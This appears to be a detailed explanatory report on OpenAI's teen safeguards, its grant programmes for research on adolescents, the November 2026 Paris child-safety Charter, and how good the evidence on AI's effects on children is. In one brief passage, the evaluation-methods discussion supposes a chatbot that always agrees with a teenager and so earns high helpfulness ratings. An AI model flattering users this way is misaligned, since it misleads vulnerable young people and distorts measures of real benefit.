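Much of the new material concerns homework. In Study Mode, which OpenAI already offered, ChatGPT asks guiding questions, breaks a problem into steps and checks whether the pupil has understood, instead of giving the solution straight away. A pupil who asks it to solve 3x + 5 = 20 might first be asked what to do with the 5. For teenagers, OpenAI added Study Hours, which are times set by the teenager or a parent when Study Mode is on by default. It also added homework reminders that direct teenagers to Study Mode when ChatGPT detects what seems to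 be a shortcut on an assignment.

Detection is difficult because the same message can come from a pupil who has copied an equation from a worksheet and wants the answer, or from one who has spent 20 minutes on it and wants to check a result. If the reminder is too sensitive, it will annoy the second pupil, who may then turn to another chatbot.

OpenAI says the design is consistent with research on learning, which has found that people remember more when they retrieve and explain material than when they only reread it. It also mentions "promising gains in student performance" from its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but gives no figures in the announcement. The retrieval research is a good reason to expect a benefit, but it doesn't establish that a 15-year-old who could get a direct answer elsewhere will keep using Study Mode, or will do better in an exam taken without the chatbot.

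Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. They can also manage features such as voice mode and group chats, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. OpenAI's safety notifications to parents already covered possible self-harm. The company extended them to eating disorders, and it limits what it tells the parent.

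A teenager can unlink the account at any time, and the parent then gets a notice. This seems a sensible compromise for a 17-year-old, who might have good reasons for privacy, but it means Quiet Hours last only as long as the teenager agrees to them. The parent would then have to resolve the matter with the teenager.

Other protections do not depend on a parent. The teenage version has stronger safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. It reminds users to take breaks and warns them before they share private images. Under OpenAI's rules, the model also should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules partly address the families' complaints about chatbots that behave like a close friend and what the rights groups had said about human-like chatbots. But the groups wanted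 companies to demonstrate safety before release, and OpenAI was releasing the product on its own judgement.

OpenAI also began to publish test results for users under 18 in its system cards, the safety and performance documents that accompany its models. The tests cover how a model handles sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm or age-restricted goods. They can show that a model gives a 15-year-old dangerous dieting advice, but finding out whether a year of daily conversations has made the 15-year-old lonelier would require studying teenagers as well as the model.

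### The $5 million programme

Three weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI invited researchers to propose studies of that kind. It offered $5 million for work on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, especially their social and emotional development. Topics included friendships, self-esteem, the ability to manage emotions, differences between cultures and age groups, and whether safeguards work. Researchers in any country could apply, and proposals could use interviews, surveys, experiments or other methods.

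Applications closed on 6 October, after four weeks. The day before the deadline, OpenAI hosted a panel on teenagers and AI in Washington, where speakers discussed how to give companies incentives to build responsible products (Langreo, 2026, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*). Lehane moderated, and the speakers included the head of the American Psychological Association, the chief scientist of everyone.ai and a representative of CodeAI, an OpenAI education partner. Many experts on this subject now meet at events that OpenAI organises. This is to be expected in a small field, but it makes reviewers with no connection to the company harder to find.

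Each award can be up to $1 million, so the programme could fund five projects of that size or many smaller ones. No more than 10% of each grant can go to indirect costs, the share that a university takes for buildings, administration and other overheads.

OpenAI's cap on overheads leaves more of each grant for research, if the university accepts it. Many American universities charge the federal government overheads of more than 50% of a project's direct costs. At a rate of 50%, a project with $900,000 in direct costs would bring in $450,000 for overheads. OpenAI's cap would allow $100,000, so the university would have to find the other $350,000 elsewhere. Charitable foundations often set similar limits. A wealthy university can cover the difference more easily than a small institute in a country where researchers have studied teenagers' use of AI very little.

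OpenAI said that a panel of "internal experts and advisors" would choose the projects. It published ten criteria:

| Subject | What the panel considers |
|---|---|
| The science | Rigour, quality of the proposal, feasibility, expertise of the team |
| The people studied | Ethics and safeguarding, attention to different populations |
| Usefulness | Relevance to public debate, potential to inform products or rules, fit with existing evidence and OpenAI's own research |
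| Independence | Ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies |

Applicants also had to disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest. The written independence criterion is useful because a panel could cite it to reject a team that seemed likely to please its funder. But the panel also considers how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, and it may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. A proposal with entirely independent methods can therefore lose because its question is of little interest to the company. Results about ChatGPT may also not apply to companion apps such as Character.AI's, which are designed differently and used for different reasons.

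The timetable suits short studies. OpenAI wants an interim update in the first three months of 2027, with early findings where appropriate. A team that heard of its award on 13 November would have about four and a half months at most. For a study of minors, it would first need approval from an ethics committee, then consent from parents and agreement from the teenagers. A survey might have early results by March, but a study that follows 14-year-olds until they are 16 would have little to report by then.

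Every funded team has to give OpenAI a final report. The company "strongly" encourages teams to publish their findings but does not make this a condition of funding. For the November pledge, it says findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. Under the $5 million programme, OpenAI could learn of a null result that the public never sees, because the researchers had no time to write it up or no journal wanted it. A requirement to post every final report online would have added little work.

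OpenAI promised to notify the successful applicants by 13 November, the day after it announced the pledge. It did not promise to name them publicly on that date, and no public list had been found by early December. The teams may know of their awards and still be negotiating the terms, since OpenAI can require a signed grant agreement before it pays.

### Telling the programmes apart

OpenAI had already run a separate $2 million programme, which opened on 1 December 2025, for research on AI and mental health in people of all ages. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications and says that the company had notified the successful applicants by 28 January 2026, but does not name them.

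Awards in that programme ranged from $5,000 to $100,000 (OpenAI, 2025). If OpenAI spent the full $2 million on $100,000 awards, it funded 20 projects, or fewer than 2% of the applications. Young people were one of several suggested topics, which included the question of how AI systems should adjust their tone for adolescents. Universities could charge indirect costs according to their own policies, which was more generous than the later programme's rules.

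OpenAI also has a smaller fund, the €500,000 *EMEA youth and wellbeing grant*, for organisations and researchers working on young people's safety in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most awards are between €25,000 and €100,000, and they can pay for research or for practical work such as AI literacy lessons.

The commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, pays for both the mental health grants and the $5 million programme, and its staff help choose the projects. With the pledge, OpenAI is offering money to a network that already belongs to an international body, so the company could have less influence over which projects are chosen, depending on the Coalition's rules.

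| | Mental health grants | Teen development programme | The pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 December 2025 | 8 September 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Amount | Up to $2 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Purpose | Research on the risks and benefits of AI for mental health, at any age | Research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17 | Shared tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children |
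| Recipient | Outside researchers who applied, with up to $100,000 each | Outside researchers who applied, with up to $1 million each | The research network under the Coalition |
| Who selects | A panel of OpenAI's researchers and experts | A panel of OpenAI's experts and advisors | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement |

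## The charter signed in Paris on 10 November 2026

The Charter, rather than OpenAI's announcement, explains how the research network will work. The French presidency (Élysée) published it on the evening of 10 November as the *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). It has a preamble, a set of common principles, a joint commitment to independent research and two annexes, the first on the organisation of the research programme and the second on evaluation methods and the communication of results. Three of the five parts concern research, so the Charter is at least as much a research agreement as a code of conduct.

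The English title, "charter of engagement", is slightly misleading because it could mean little more than an agreement to keep talking. In French, "engagement" means a commitment. The commitment is voluntary, though, as advisers to President Macron said four days before the signing, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Macron sitúa la protección de menores ante la IA* (2026).

### The preamble and the common principles

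A preamble usually gives the reasons for an agreement and sets no specific obligations, so a company can hardly break it. It can still matter when people later disagree about a vague clause and use the preamble to work out the clause's purpose.

The common principles apply more directly to products. OpenAI describes them as principles for "safe, age-appropriate AI". The most important one for families may be that companies test their own systems before release, "where relevant", according to Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026).

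Those two words give a company a lot of discretion. Suppose it changes its general chatbot to remember more of a user's past conversations, mainly to help office workers. Many 15-year-olds would get the new memory at the same time, and memory is one of the features that the families suing OpenAI object to. The company could decide that a test with young users is clearly relevant, or it could treat the change as a business feature and skip the test, and in either case say it had kept to the Charter.

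Some limit of this kind is sensible, because products such as software for inspecting welds don't need to be tested with children. But a narrower exception, for products that minors can't use, would have covered such software without leaving the decision on chatbots to their makers.

A company that follows this principle also decides whether a test is necessary, designs it and judges the result, unless another clause gives the job to an outsider. OpenAI already worked this way when it tested its own safety updates in May.

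### The commitment to research

Macron's advisers said on 6 November that, under the research commitment, the companies would contribute money and technical help to developing evaluation methods, make data easier to access and support independent researchers, Aristegui Noticias reported. The aim was to measure the possible effects of AI on minors' mental health, cognitive development and behaviour. The advisers spoke before the signing, so the final terms may differ.

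If they do not, OpenAI has accepted a data obligation that it did not mention in its own announcement, and researchers could cite the Charter when they request usage records.

They would still have to agree with the company on what form access would take. At one extreme, OpenAI could publish totals, such as the share of teenage accounts that are active after midnight. At the other, researchers could study individual records, with names removed and the consent of the teenagers and their parents. A company could also keep the records on its own computers, run the researchers' analysis there and hand back only the results.

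The choice between totals and individual data determines which questions a team can answer. Suppose a team wants to know whether late-night chatbot use shortens sleep. A total might show that 8% of teenage accounts are active after midnight, but not whether those teenagers sleep less than others. To find out, the team has to match each participant's hours of use with that person's sleep record, which requires individual data and a way to link the records without exposing anyone's conversations. A company that published only totals could reasonably claim to have made access to data easier, but the team still couldn't answer its question.

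"Contribute", "make easier" and "support" are also hard to enforce because they have no amount or deadline attached. OpenAI has since specified an amount for its own contribution. A comparable promise on data would specify the types of record, the age groups and the date by which a team could start work.

### How the research programme is meant to work

Macron's advisers wanted companies, governments, researchers and international organisations to take part in the programme. Neither they nor OpenAI said publicly which of these groups would set the research questions or choose the teams. The first annex covers both decisions, and they are where the programme could differ most from OpenAI's own grants, whose selection panel includes company staff.

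In public research funding, a ministry or council often sets a broad subject, such as chatbots and loneliness, and a committee of scientists then picks the best proposals without consulting it. The same arrangement would suit the Coalition. Governments and companies could set the questions they need answered, and scientists with no stake in the products could decide which researchers are able to answer them.

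The phrase "research network" could also mean that the Coalition has already assembled its teams and does not intend to hold an open competition. This would save months, but an excellent group outside the network would have no obvious way to apply for the money, so the original choice of teams would be very important.

The second annex covers both evaluation methods and the communication of results, which makes sense because outsiders can check OpenAI's promise to publish every finding only if they know which studies began. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering a trial, with its main outcome, before they recruit the first patient. If a team registered a study of 2,000 pupils in January 2027 and had published nothing by 2029, anyone could ask what happened.

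OpenAI's statement that teams "retain control over their conclusions" rules out a company veto over those conclusions, but not sending the company an advance copy of the results. An advance copy can be useful. If a team found a way of phrasing questions that reliably gets a chatbot to describe methods of self-harm, and published it at once, teenagers could copy it before the company had fixed the fault. For this reason, security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the maker about 90 days, and then publish whether or not the maker has acted.

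An advance copy becomes a problem when the company can extend the delay or when its "comments" turn into a negotiation over the wording. A fixed review period and a list of what the company may ask to remove, such as personal data, would prevent most of that.

### Who signed

OpenAI has confirmed that it signed. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, was also due to sign on 10 November, according to Aristegui Noticias and *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026), a report for the French technology site Clubic. Aristegui Noticias mentioned several technology companies but named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Both reports came out before the ceremony, so they are good evidence that Anthropic intended to sign but weaker evidence that it did.

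The charter's other signatories can't be inferred from the Paris Call, a separate text on AI safety that OpenAI signed the same week. Stanciuc names ten companies behind the Paris Call and reports that Google and Meta did not sign it. But a company could reject one text and accept the other, because shutdown mechanisms for advanced models have little to do with research on children.

Google, Meta and Character.AI still matter a great deal to the Charter. Google and Meta both offer chatbots that teenagers use, and Meta also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, where many teenagers already spend time. Research that covered only ChatGPT and Claude could miss companion apps such as Character.AI, where emotional dependence is most likely. Researchers can test any public chatbot without its maker's permission, but they need that permission to obtain its usage records.

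### The certification that Macron announced

On 9 November, the day before the signing, Macron announced that AI companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and a pre-certification", and that the models would be studied before children could use them. Le Courrier de France quotes the announcement and reports that the word "certification" does not appear in the Charter.

A study can end in a report that nobody has to act on. In an audit, someone checks a product against stated criteria and records where it falls short. Certification adds a decision to pass or fail the product, and where the law requires a certificate, the maker can't sell the product without one. If Le Courrier de France is right, the companies promised to do some testing of their own, and nobody gained the power to fail their products.

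Le Courrier de France calls itself the first French newspaper produced entirely by an AI, which is a reason for caution because language models can invent quotations. But the claim that a word is missing from a published text is unusually easy to check, and other accounts are consistent with it. The advisers who briefed journalists on 6 November described a voluntary agreement to cooperate on research, with no approval process. OpenAI does not mention certification either.

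The French presidency's summary of the Forum is also weaker than Macron's announcement. According to the Élysée, participants made concrete commitments to guarantee that AI tools "intended for children" are tested and evaluated beforehand. The summary does not specify who does the testing or what happens to a tool that does badly. Le Courrier de France is the only source for the exact words "where relevant", but together the accounts make it likely that the Charter contains no certification scheme.

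The phrase "intended for children" may narrow the promise further. It covers talking toys and ChatGPT for Teens, but not the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used and which a teenager gets today if OpenAI's age prediction wrongly classifies them as an adult. Macron had spoken of models put "in the hands of children", which would cover any chatbot that children use.

European toy law offers a middle way between self-testing and full certification. A toy maker may check its own product if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant risks, though regulators can withdraw the toy if the maker got it wrong. If no such standards exist, an independent laboratory has to examine the toy before it goes on sale. Chatbots lack the official standards that this kind of self-testing requires.

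This allows a more generous reading of the gap between the announcement and the text. Macron spoke of accepting a principle, and the research programme could supply the measures a later certification scheme would need. A certificate issued in 2026 might have rested on tests nobody had shown to be meaningful, and parents would have trusted it anyway. But someone who heard only the announcement would have expected an outside check, and the companies do not appear to have agreed to one.

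Macron went further still in an interview with the newspaper Les Echos, arguing for a ban on uses of AI that put children at risk (Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026)). A voluntary charter cannot impose such a ban, so France would need a law, and probably a European one.

### The case for a voluntary text and the case against

The best argument for a voluntary charter is speed. The Coalition launched in July, and OpenAI signed its charter in November. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, took more than three years to go from the first proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, long enough for a 13-year-old to turn 16. ChatGPT was released during that time, and lawmakers had to rewrite parts of the bill to cover systems like it.

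A voluntary charter can also apply across borders. The United States is not a member of the Coalition and French law applies only in France, but OpenAI can apply the same promise to its users everywhere. This matters for families like Mathias Habib's in Lebanon, who will get little protection from American or European law.

The charter is also easier to revise than a statute, which legislators would have to amend. If researchers find in the first year that the data they receive is useless, the parties can change the terms at a meeting.

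The Charter is voluntary, and a company faces no penalty for breaking its commitments or leaving. Twitter, for example, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation in 2018 and left without penalty in 2023, after a change of owner. Voluntary texts also tend to attract companies that already follow most of their terms, while those with the weakest protections can stay out and avoid the cost.

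Political attention may also fade, because Macron has been the Charter's main sponsor and his term ends in 2027. His office says the Paris Peace Forum, which he founded, will continue under his successor. The Forum is an association funded by companies, foundations and governments, and has no authority over AI companies.

"No sanction" is a slight exaggeration, because under EU consumer law a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it can be found to have misled customers. The commitment has to be firm and verifiable, and a court probably wouldn't consider a promise to test "where relevant" to be either. A promise to publish every finding by a set date could meet the standard. In the United States, the states now suing OpenAI base much of their case on what the company told parents about safety, and a signed charter gives them another public statement to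 compare with its conduct.

The Charter's voluntary form therefore seems better suited to its research commitments than to its safety principles. Research needs willing cooperation on things like data formats, and outsiders can notice fairly quickly if the money or records do not arrive, whereas nobody outside a company would know if it decided not to run a safety test.

### Two other texts from the same week

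The Paris Peace Forum launched the Children First Declaration on the same day as the Charter. Macron's advisers said the Declaration was for governments, international organisations and companies. OpenAI's announcement is only about the Charter, but its web address contains the Declaration's name, which makes the two easier to confuse.

The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026) is much broader and opens with child deaths, hunger and displacement. Almost five million children a year die before their fifth birthday, and one in four children under five lives in severe food poverty. The Declaration argues for spending on the "first thousand days" of life, when deprivation can do damage that later spending can't fully repair. It treats digital environments as one influence on how children learn and develop, alongside health, schooling and safety from violence. It leaves each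 country to lead its own work.

The Declaration is a useful reminder that a chatbot's safety settings are a minor concern for a child in a refugee camp. But a government could support all of it without asking anything of an AI company.

News reports are sometimes unclear about which text they cover. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) can't be about the Paris Call, because the United Arab Emirates was not one of the six countries that signed it. It could be about Children First, as the word "declaration" suggests, or the Charter, as "AI safety" suggests.

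The Paris Call concerns the most advanced AI models and the risks they pose to everyone. It opens with a commitment to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Macron listed its priorities as independent and public evaluation of such models, shared warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak, and the signatories did not agree on common limits for risk, as Stanciuc reported. The Charter is open to much the same criticism.

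| | Paris Call | Children First Declaration | The Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Subject | Safety of the most advanced AI models | Children's health, nutrition, education and protection | AI that children use, and research on its effects |
| Participants | Ten companies and six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain | Intended for governments, international organisations and companies | OpenAI signed; Anthropic was due to sign |
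| Main demand on AI companies | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | None specific to AI in its opening points | Testing before release "where relevant", and support for independent research |

### The planned EU Kids Act

Macron's advisers said that France wanted the research to feed into European and national legislation. The EU Kids Act is the most likely place for it. OpenAI does not give a date for the Act or describe its contents.

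The Act probably grew out of a process that began in September 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced an expert panel on children's safety online. The panel's co-chairs, Maria Melchior and Jörg Fegert, presented their report in July 2026, and von der Leyen promised legislative proposals based on it. The best account of what those proposals might contain is 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), a letter to von der Leyen of 8 September from more than 140 organisations and experts, though it does not use the name "Kids Act".

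The panel considered AI systems, video games and video-sharing platforms as well as social media. It wanted providers to prove that their services are safe and suitable for all minors. This is close to what the rights groups had asked for in July. The panel also allowed for age restrictions, provided they are proportionate and respect children's rights.

The letter's signatories wanted the EU to add minimum standards for each age group up to 18, which every service open to minors would have to meet, and bans or age limits on features known to be high-risk. For a chatbot, such rules might allow homework help at 13 but restrict romantic role play to adults. They might also set a separate age limit for long-term memory of intimate details. OpenAI already has some similar rules for teenagers, but it wrote them itself and can change them at any time.

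None of this is law. The Commission has the sole right to propose most EU legislation, which the European Parliament and member state governments then amend and must agree on. Companies usually get more time to adapt after that. If the Kids Act took as long as the AI Act, today's 13-year-olds would be close to adulthood before it protected them. A narrower law with strong political support could move faster.

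Under a binding Act, the Charter's testing principle would lose most of its importance in Europe, because the company would have a legal duty to prove safety instead of deciding for itself when a test is relevant. The Charter's research could become more important, since providers and regulators would both need an accepted way to show that a service is safe for a 14-year-old.

The Coalition's evaluation methods could work under the Kids Act much as the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models works under the AI Act. Companies can follow that code to show that they comply with the law. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 but still has to meet the legal requirements by other means. Similarly, a company could ignore the Coalition's methods, but it would have to convince a regulator that its own tests were as good.

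The law could also address researchers' access to data. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms and search engines, and a national regulator decides whether the request is justified. If the Kids Act gave researchers a similar right for chatbots, the companies could no longer decide alone how much access to give.

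If the measures had legal force, their designers' choices would have greater consequences. When only researchers use a questionnaire on emotional dependence, a poor result can embarrass a company. If the result determined whether OpenAI's chatbot could stay on the European market, a small change in the questionnaire's wording or passing score could be worth far more to the company than the $2 million it has pledged.

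## Measuring how AI affects children

On the day the Charter came out, Emmanuel Macron also received a report on the risks of generative AI. It came from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), which advises the French government on digital technology. Its commission of nine independent experts held 55 hearings with health professionals, researchers, companies, child protection groups and others, and made 18 recommendations, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026).

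The psychiatrists Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard chaired the commission with the AI researcher Serena Villata. They studied users of all ages but paid particular attention to minors. The CIANum report also has a section on educational benefits, which the experts think depend on how a tool is designed and used.

The commission wants developers to remove any emotional bias from these systems, according to *IA : tous vulnérables*, a CNRS interview with Villata. To enforce such a rule, a regulator would have to measure a chatbot's emotional effect on a child. Three of the figures that the commission and the presidency published illustrate how easily such measurements go wrong.

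### The 55% figure

*Protéger sans empêcher*, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's summary of the report, says that using chatbots for writing tasks would reduce "cognitive amplitude" by 55%, a figure it credits to researchers at MIT. Le Courrier de France reports that the presidency's web page uses "cognitive faculties" instead. A parent who read either version could easily conclude that a child who writes with ChatGPT loses more than half of their ability to think.

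The figure comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study that Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT released in 2025. They recruited 54 people aged 18 to 39 from the Boston area, as Chow reported in *Time*, and divided them into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with Google's search engine and the third with no tool. Participants had 20 minutes to write and wore scalp electrodes that measured their brains' electrical activity.

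The researchers used those signals to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity in one area of the brain appears to influence activity in another. Connectivity differed by up to 55% between two of the groups, according to Le Courrier de France. That figure compares different people during one task and does not measure a loss of ability in anyone.

Low brain connectivity doesn't necessarily mean poor thinking. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna explains that more connectivity is not in itself good or bad, because it can come from deeper engagement or from inefficient thinking or overload. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, the researchers ask journalists not to use words such as "harm" and "damage" about the study.

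In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, but even that would have required about 100 people. Only 18 participants completed the last session, in which people switched between writing with and without ChatGPT.

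The study did find that people who had used ChatGPT were much worse at quoting from their own essays afterwards. But people tend to remember sentences they composed themselves, so the difference could simply reflect who wrote the text. Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search engine group quoted as well as the group with no tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on any outside tool builds up a "cognitive debt".

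A study of adults writing short essays can't establish how doing homework with a chatbot for a year affects a 12-year-old. The commission may still be right to worry about children relying on chatbots to think for them.

### The 92% and 10.6% figures

The CIANum also writes that 92% of teenagers admit to spending more time on these tools than they would like. According to Le Courrier de France, this figure comes from a survey of 764 young users that asked about four types of tool. The 92% includes everyone who said this about at least one type. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the share was 45%.

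The share of people who say yes to at least one item rises quickly as the list gets longer. Suppose 45% of young people say yes for each of the four types, and their answers are unrelated. The share who say no to all four is then 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 9%, so 91% say yes at least once. The real answers are probably related, and the other three types may have had quite different percentages. Still, a figure above 90% is possible even if only a minority of young people overuse any given tool.

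All 764 respondents were already users, so the result doesn't apply to teenagers in general. Many people also spend longer than they meant to on television or games without having a disorder, and the commission notes in the full report that the figure is not a clinical indicator. The 45% is high enough to be worrying and would have been a better number to publish.

The third figure is that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent on AI. Le Courrier de France traces it to an association's survey of 107 young people, eleven of whom counted as dependent. Eleven out of 107 is 10.3%, so the association may have weighted the answers, or three people may have skipped a question (11 out of 104 is 10.6%).

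With so few people, chance can greatly affect the result. If the 107 had been a random sample of French pupils, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 6% to 17%. That range is the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 107, calculated with the Wilson method, which works well for small counts. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated random samples.

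The survey's recruitment method is a bigger problem than its sample size. An association usually reaches young people through its own workshops, partner schools or social media, and nothing suggests that this one drew names at random from a list of all pupils. Suppose that 5% of pupils are dependent, and that they are twice as likely to take part because the subject interests them. The survey would then have 10 dependent respondents for every 95 others, and would put the rate at 10 out of 105, or 9.5%.

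A larger sample would not correct this error. With 1,070 respondents and the same proportion, the estimate would still be about twice the true 5%. The interval would shrink to about 9% to 12%, so the true value would be even further outside it.

Le Courrier de France, whose articles are written by an AI, is the only source for the make-up of these two surveys, so their details are less certain than those of the MIT study. If those details are right, the commission's figures are weak evidence about French children, though its concerns could still be justified.

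### What surveys can establish

A good survey can show how common something is at a particular time. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed a representative sample of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 who live with their parents and found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between about 51% and 57%, if the teenagers understood the question and answered honestly.

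Survey results also depend on who answers. In a French YouGov survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used AI such as ChatGPT, but only 26% of parents knew about it, according to Euronews' *Les enfants français utilisent bien plus l'IA* (2026). A survey of parents alone might have missed about a third of the users.

Surveys are less reliable for measuring benefits, because people judge some of them poorly. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* draws on answers from nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France. Most said that chatbots help them understand content more deeply, but they would need a test to know how much they had learned. A substantial share, especially in the United States, said they felt less creative when using AI, which they can judge for themselves.

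*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* is probably the best survey on emotional support. It was conducted in February and March 2025 with just over 1,000 people aged 12 to 21 from two panels that recruit households at random. About 13% had asked generative AI for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and about 93% of those found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

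This result is encouraging, but the sample included adults, and nobody checked whether the advice was sound or whether the young people felt better a month later. A chatbot that always agrees with a teenager might also get a high rating. But the same paper reports that 40% of American adolescents with a major depressive episode had received no mental health care. For many of them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all, so a fair study of benefits would have to compare using a chatbot with getting no help.

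### Why heavy use and distress go together

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is one of the more useful surveys of minors because it includes children as young as nine. The research firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among daily AI users, 54% said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never.

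The gap is 21 percentage points. Each group had roughly 300 children, so the 95% interval is about 13 to 29 points if SSRS's sample can be treated as a simple random sample. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the gap alone doesn't show whether AI makes children lonely.

A child who spends every evening with a chatbot may become lonely because she sees less of her friends, or she may turn to the chatbot because she is already lonely and nobody else is available. Common Sense Media mentions both possibilities. A third is that another factor, such as age, could affect both chatbot use and loneliness. Among those aged 13 to 17, 29% used AI daily, compared with 17% of those aged 9 to 12. If teenagers are also lonelier than younger children for reasons such as a change of school, daily users will be lonelier on average even if AI has no effect.

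Researchers can control for age by comparing children of the same age. They can do the same for family income or anything else they have measured, but not for things they didn't ask about, such as a bereavement or bullying by a classmate.

The share of children who felt lonely rose most, by 11 points, between those who hardly ever used AI and those who used it about once a month. It was 44% among monthly users and 47% among weekly users. Using AI once a month is unlikely to have displaced many friendships, so part of the gap probably reflects differences between the children that existed before they started using it.

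Common Sense Media similarly found that 56% of children who struggle to stay focused on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children. AI could be weakening their concentration, but children who find the work hard also have more reason to look for help.

### Diaries and usage records

In a diary study, a phone prompts each child several times a day to report their mood and what they have been doing. Researchers can then compare the same child on different days, which rules out stable differences between children, such as temperament or family income, as explanations. Suppose a 14-year-old usually feels low before she opens a chatbot, better an hour later and worse than usual the next morning. A questionnaire at the end of the month would miss that sequence.

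A diary study can't prove that using a chatbot caused a child's bad mood the next day, because a quarrel at school might explain both. Children also tire of the diary prompts, and those having the worst week may be the first to stop answering.

Usage records don't depend on a child's memory, and they can reveal topics that a teenager would not admit to in a survey. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* studied the keystrokes that young people typed into generative AI apps to find out what they discuss. But keystrokes contain only the child's side of the conversation, so researchers can't see whether the chatbot calmed a frightened child or made things worse. Families also have to agree to the recording, and teenagers who know about it may have their private conversations elsewhere. AI companies have both sides, but even a full conversation doesn't show how the child felt, so researchers would also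 need a diary or questionnaire from the same child.

### Following the same children

To find out which came first, researchers can question the same children repeatedly. In the simplest version they measure loneliness and chatbot use at age 13 and again at 14. They then predict loneliness at 14 from both earlier measurements:

loneliness at 14 = *a* × loneliness at 13 + *b* × chatbot use at 13 + other factors

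If *b* is clearly above zero, heavy users became lonelier than children who started out equally lonely but used chatbots less. Researchers also test the reverse, whether loneliness at 13 predicts heavier use at 14. The result is much better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness, because a divorce between the two dates, for example, could affect both chatbot use and loneliness.

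*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review of the field, describes one such study of Chinese adolescents with an average age of about 13. The study had 5,057 participants at first and 3,843 a semester later. The share with AI dependence rose from 17% to 24%.

Part of that increase could come from children dropping out of the study. If the first percentage covers all 5,057 children, about 867 of them were dependent. In the extreme case that all 1,214 who left were non-dependent, the 3,843 who stayed would have had a rate of 22.6% from the beginning, and the real increase would be less than two points.

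*AI Technology Panic*, a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, found that mental health problems predicted later AI dependence, but not the reverse. This supports the idea that unhappy children turn to AI. But the study covered only one semester, and the children were using the chatbots of several years ago, which were less capable of acting as companions.

Long studies also need planning from the start, including a secure code to link each child's answers over time and enough money to continue for years. The questionnaire in the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) is anonymous, which protects the teenagers and may make them more honest. But because researchers can't tell which answers came from which teenager, they can't match them to a second questionnaire a year later.

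### Randomised trials

The most reliable way to test whether a chatbot affects children is to choose at random which pupils get it. With enough pupils, the two groups will be similar on average in loneliness, ability, family background and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from what the researchers did.

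Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested an AI tutor this way in Nigeria, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025). First-year senior secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in after-school English sessions for six weeks. Their English scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than the control group's, a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

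That is a considerable gain for six weeks. But the control group had no extra sessions, and teachers guided the pupils who used Copilot. The trial therefore shows that the whole programme worked, but not how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from the extra teaching time.

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints, and the rest with only their textbook and notes. All then took an exam without AI.

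| | Score in practice, compared with textbook group | Score in exam without AI, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

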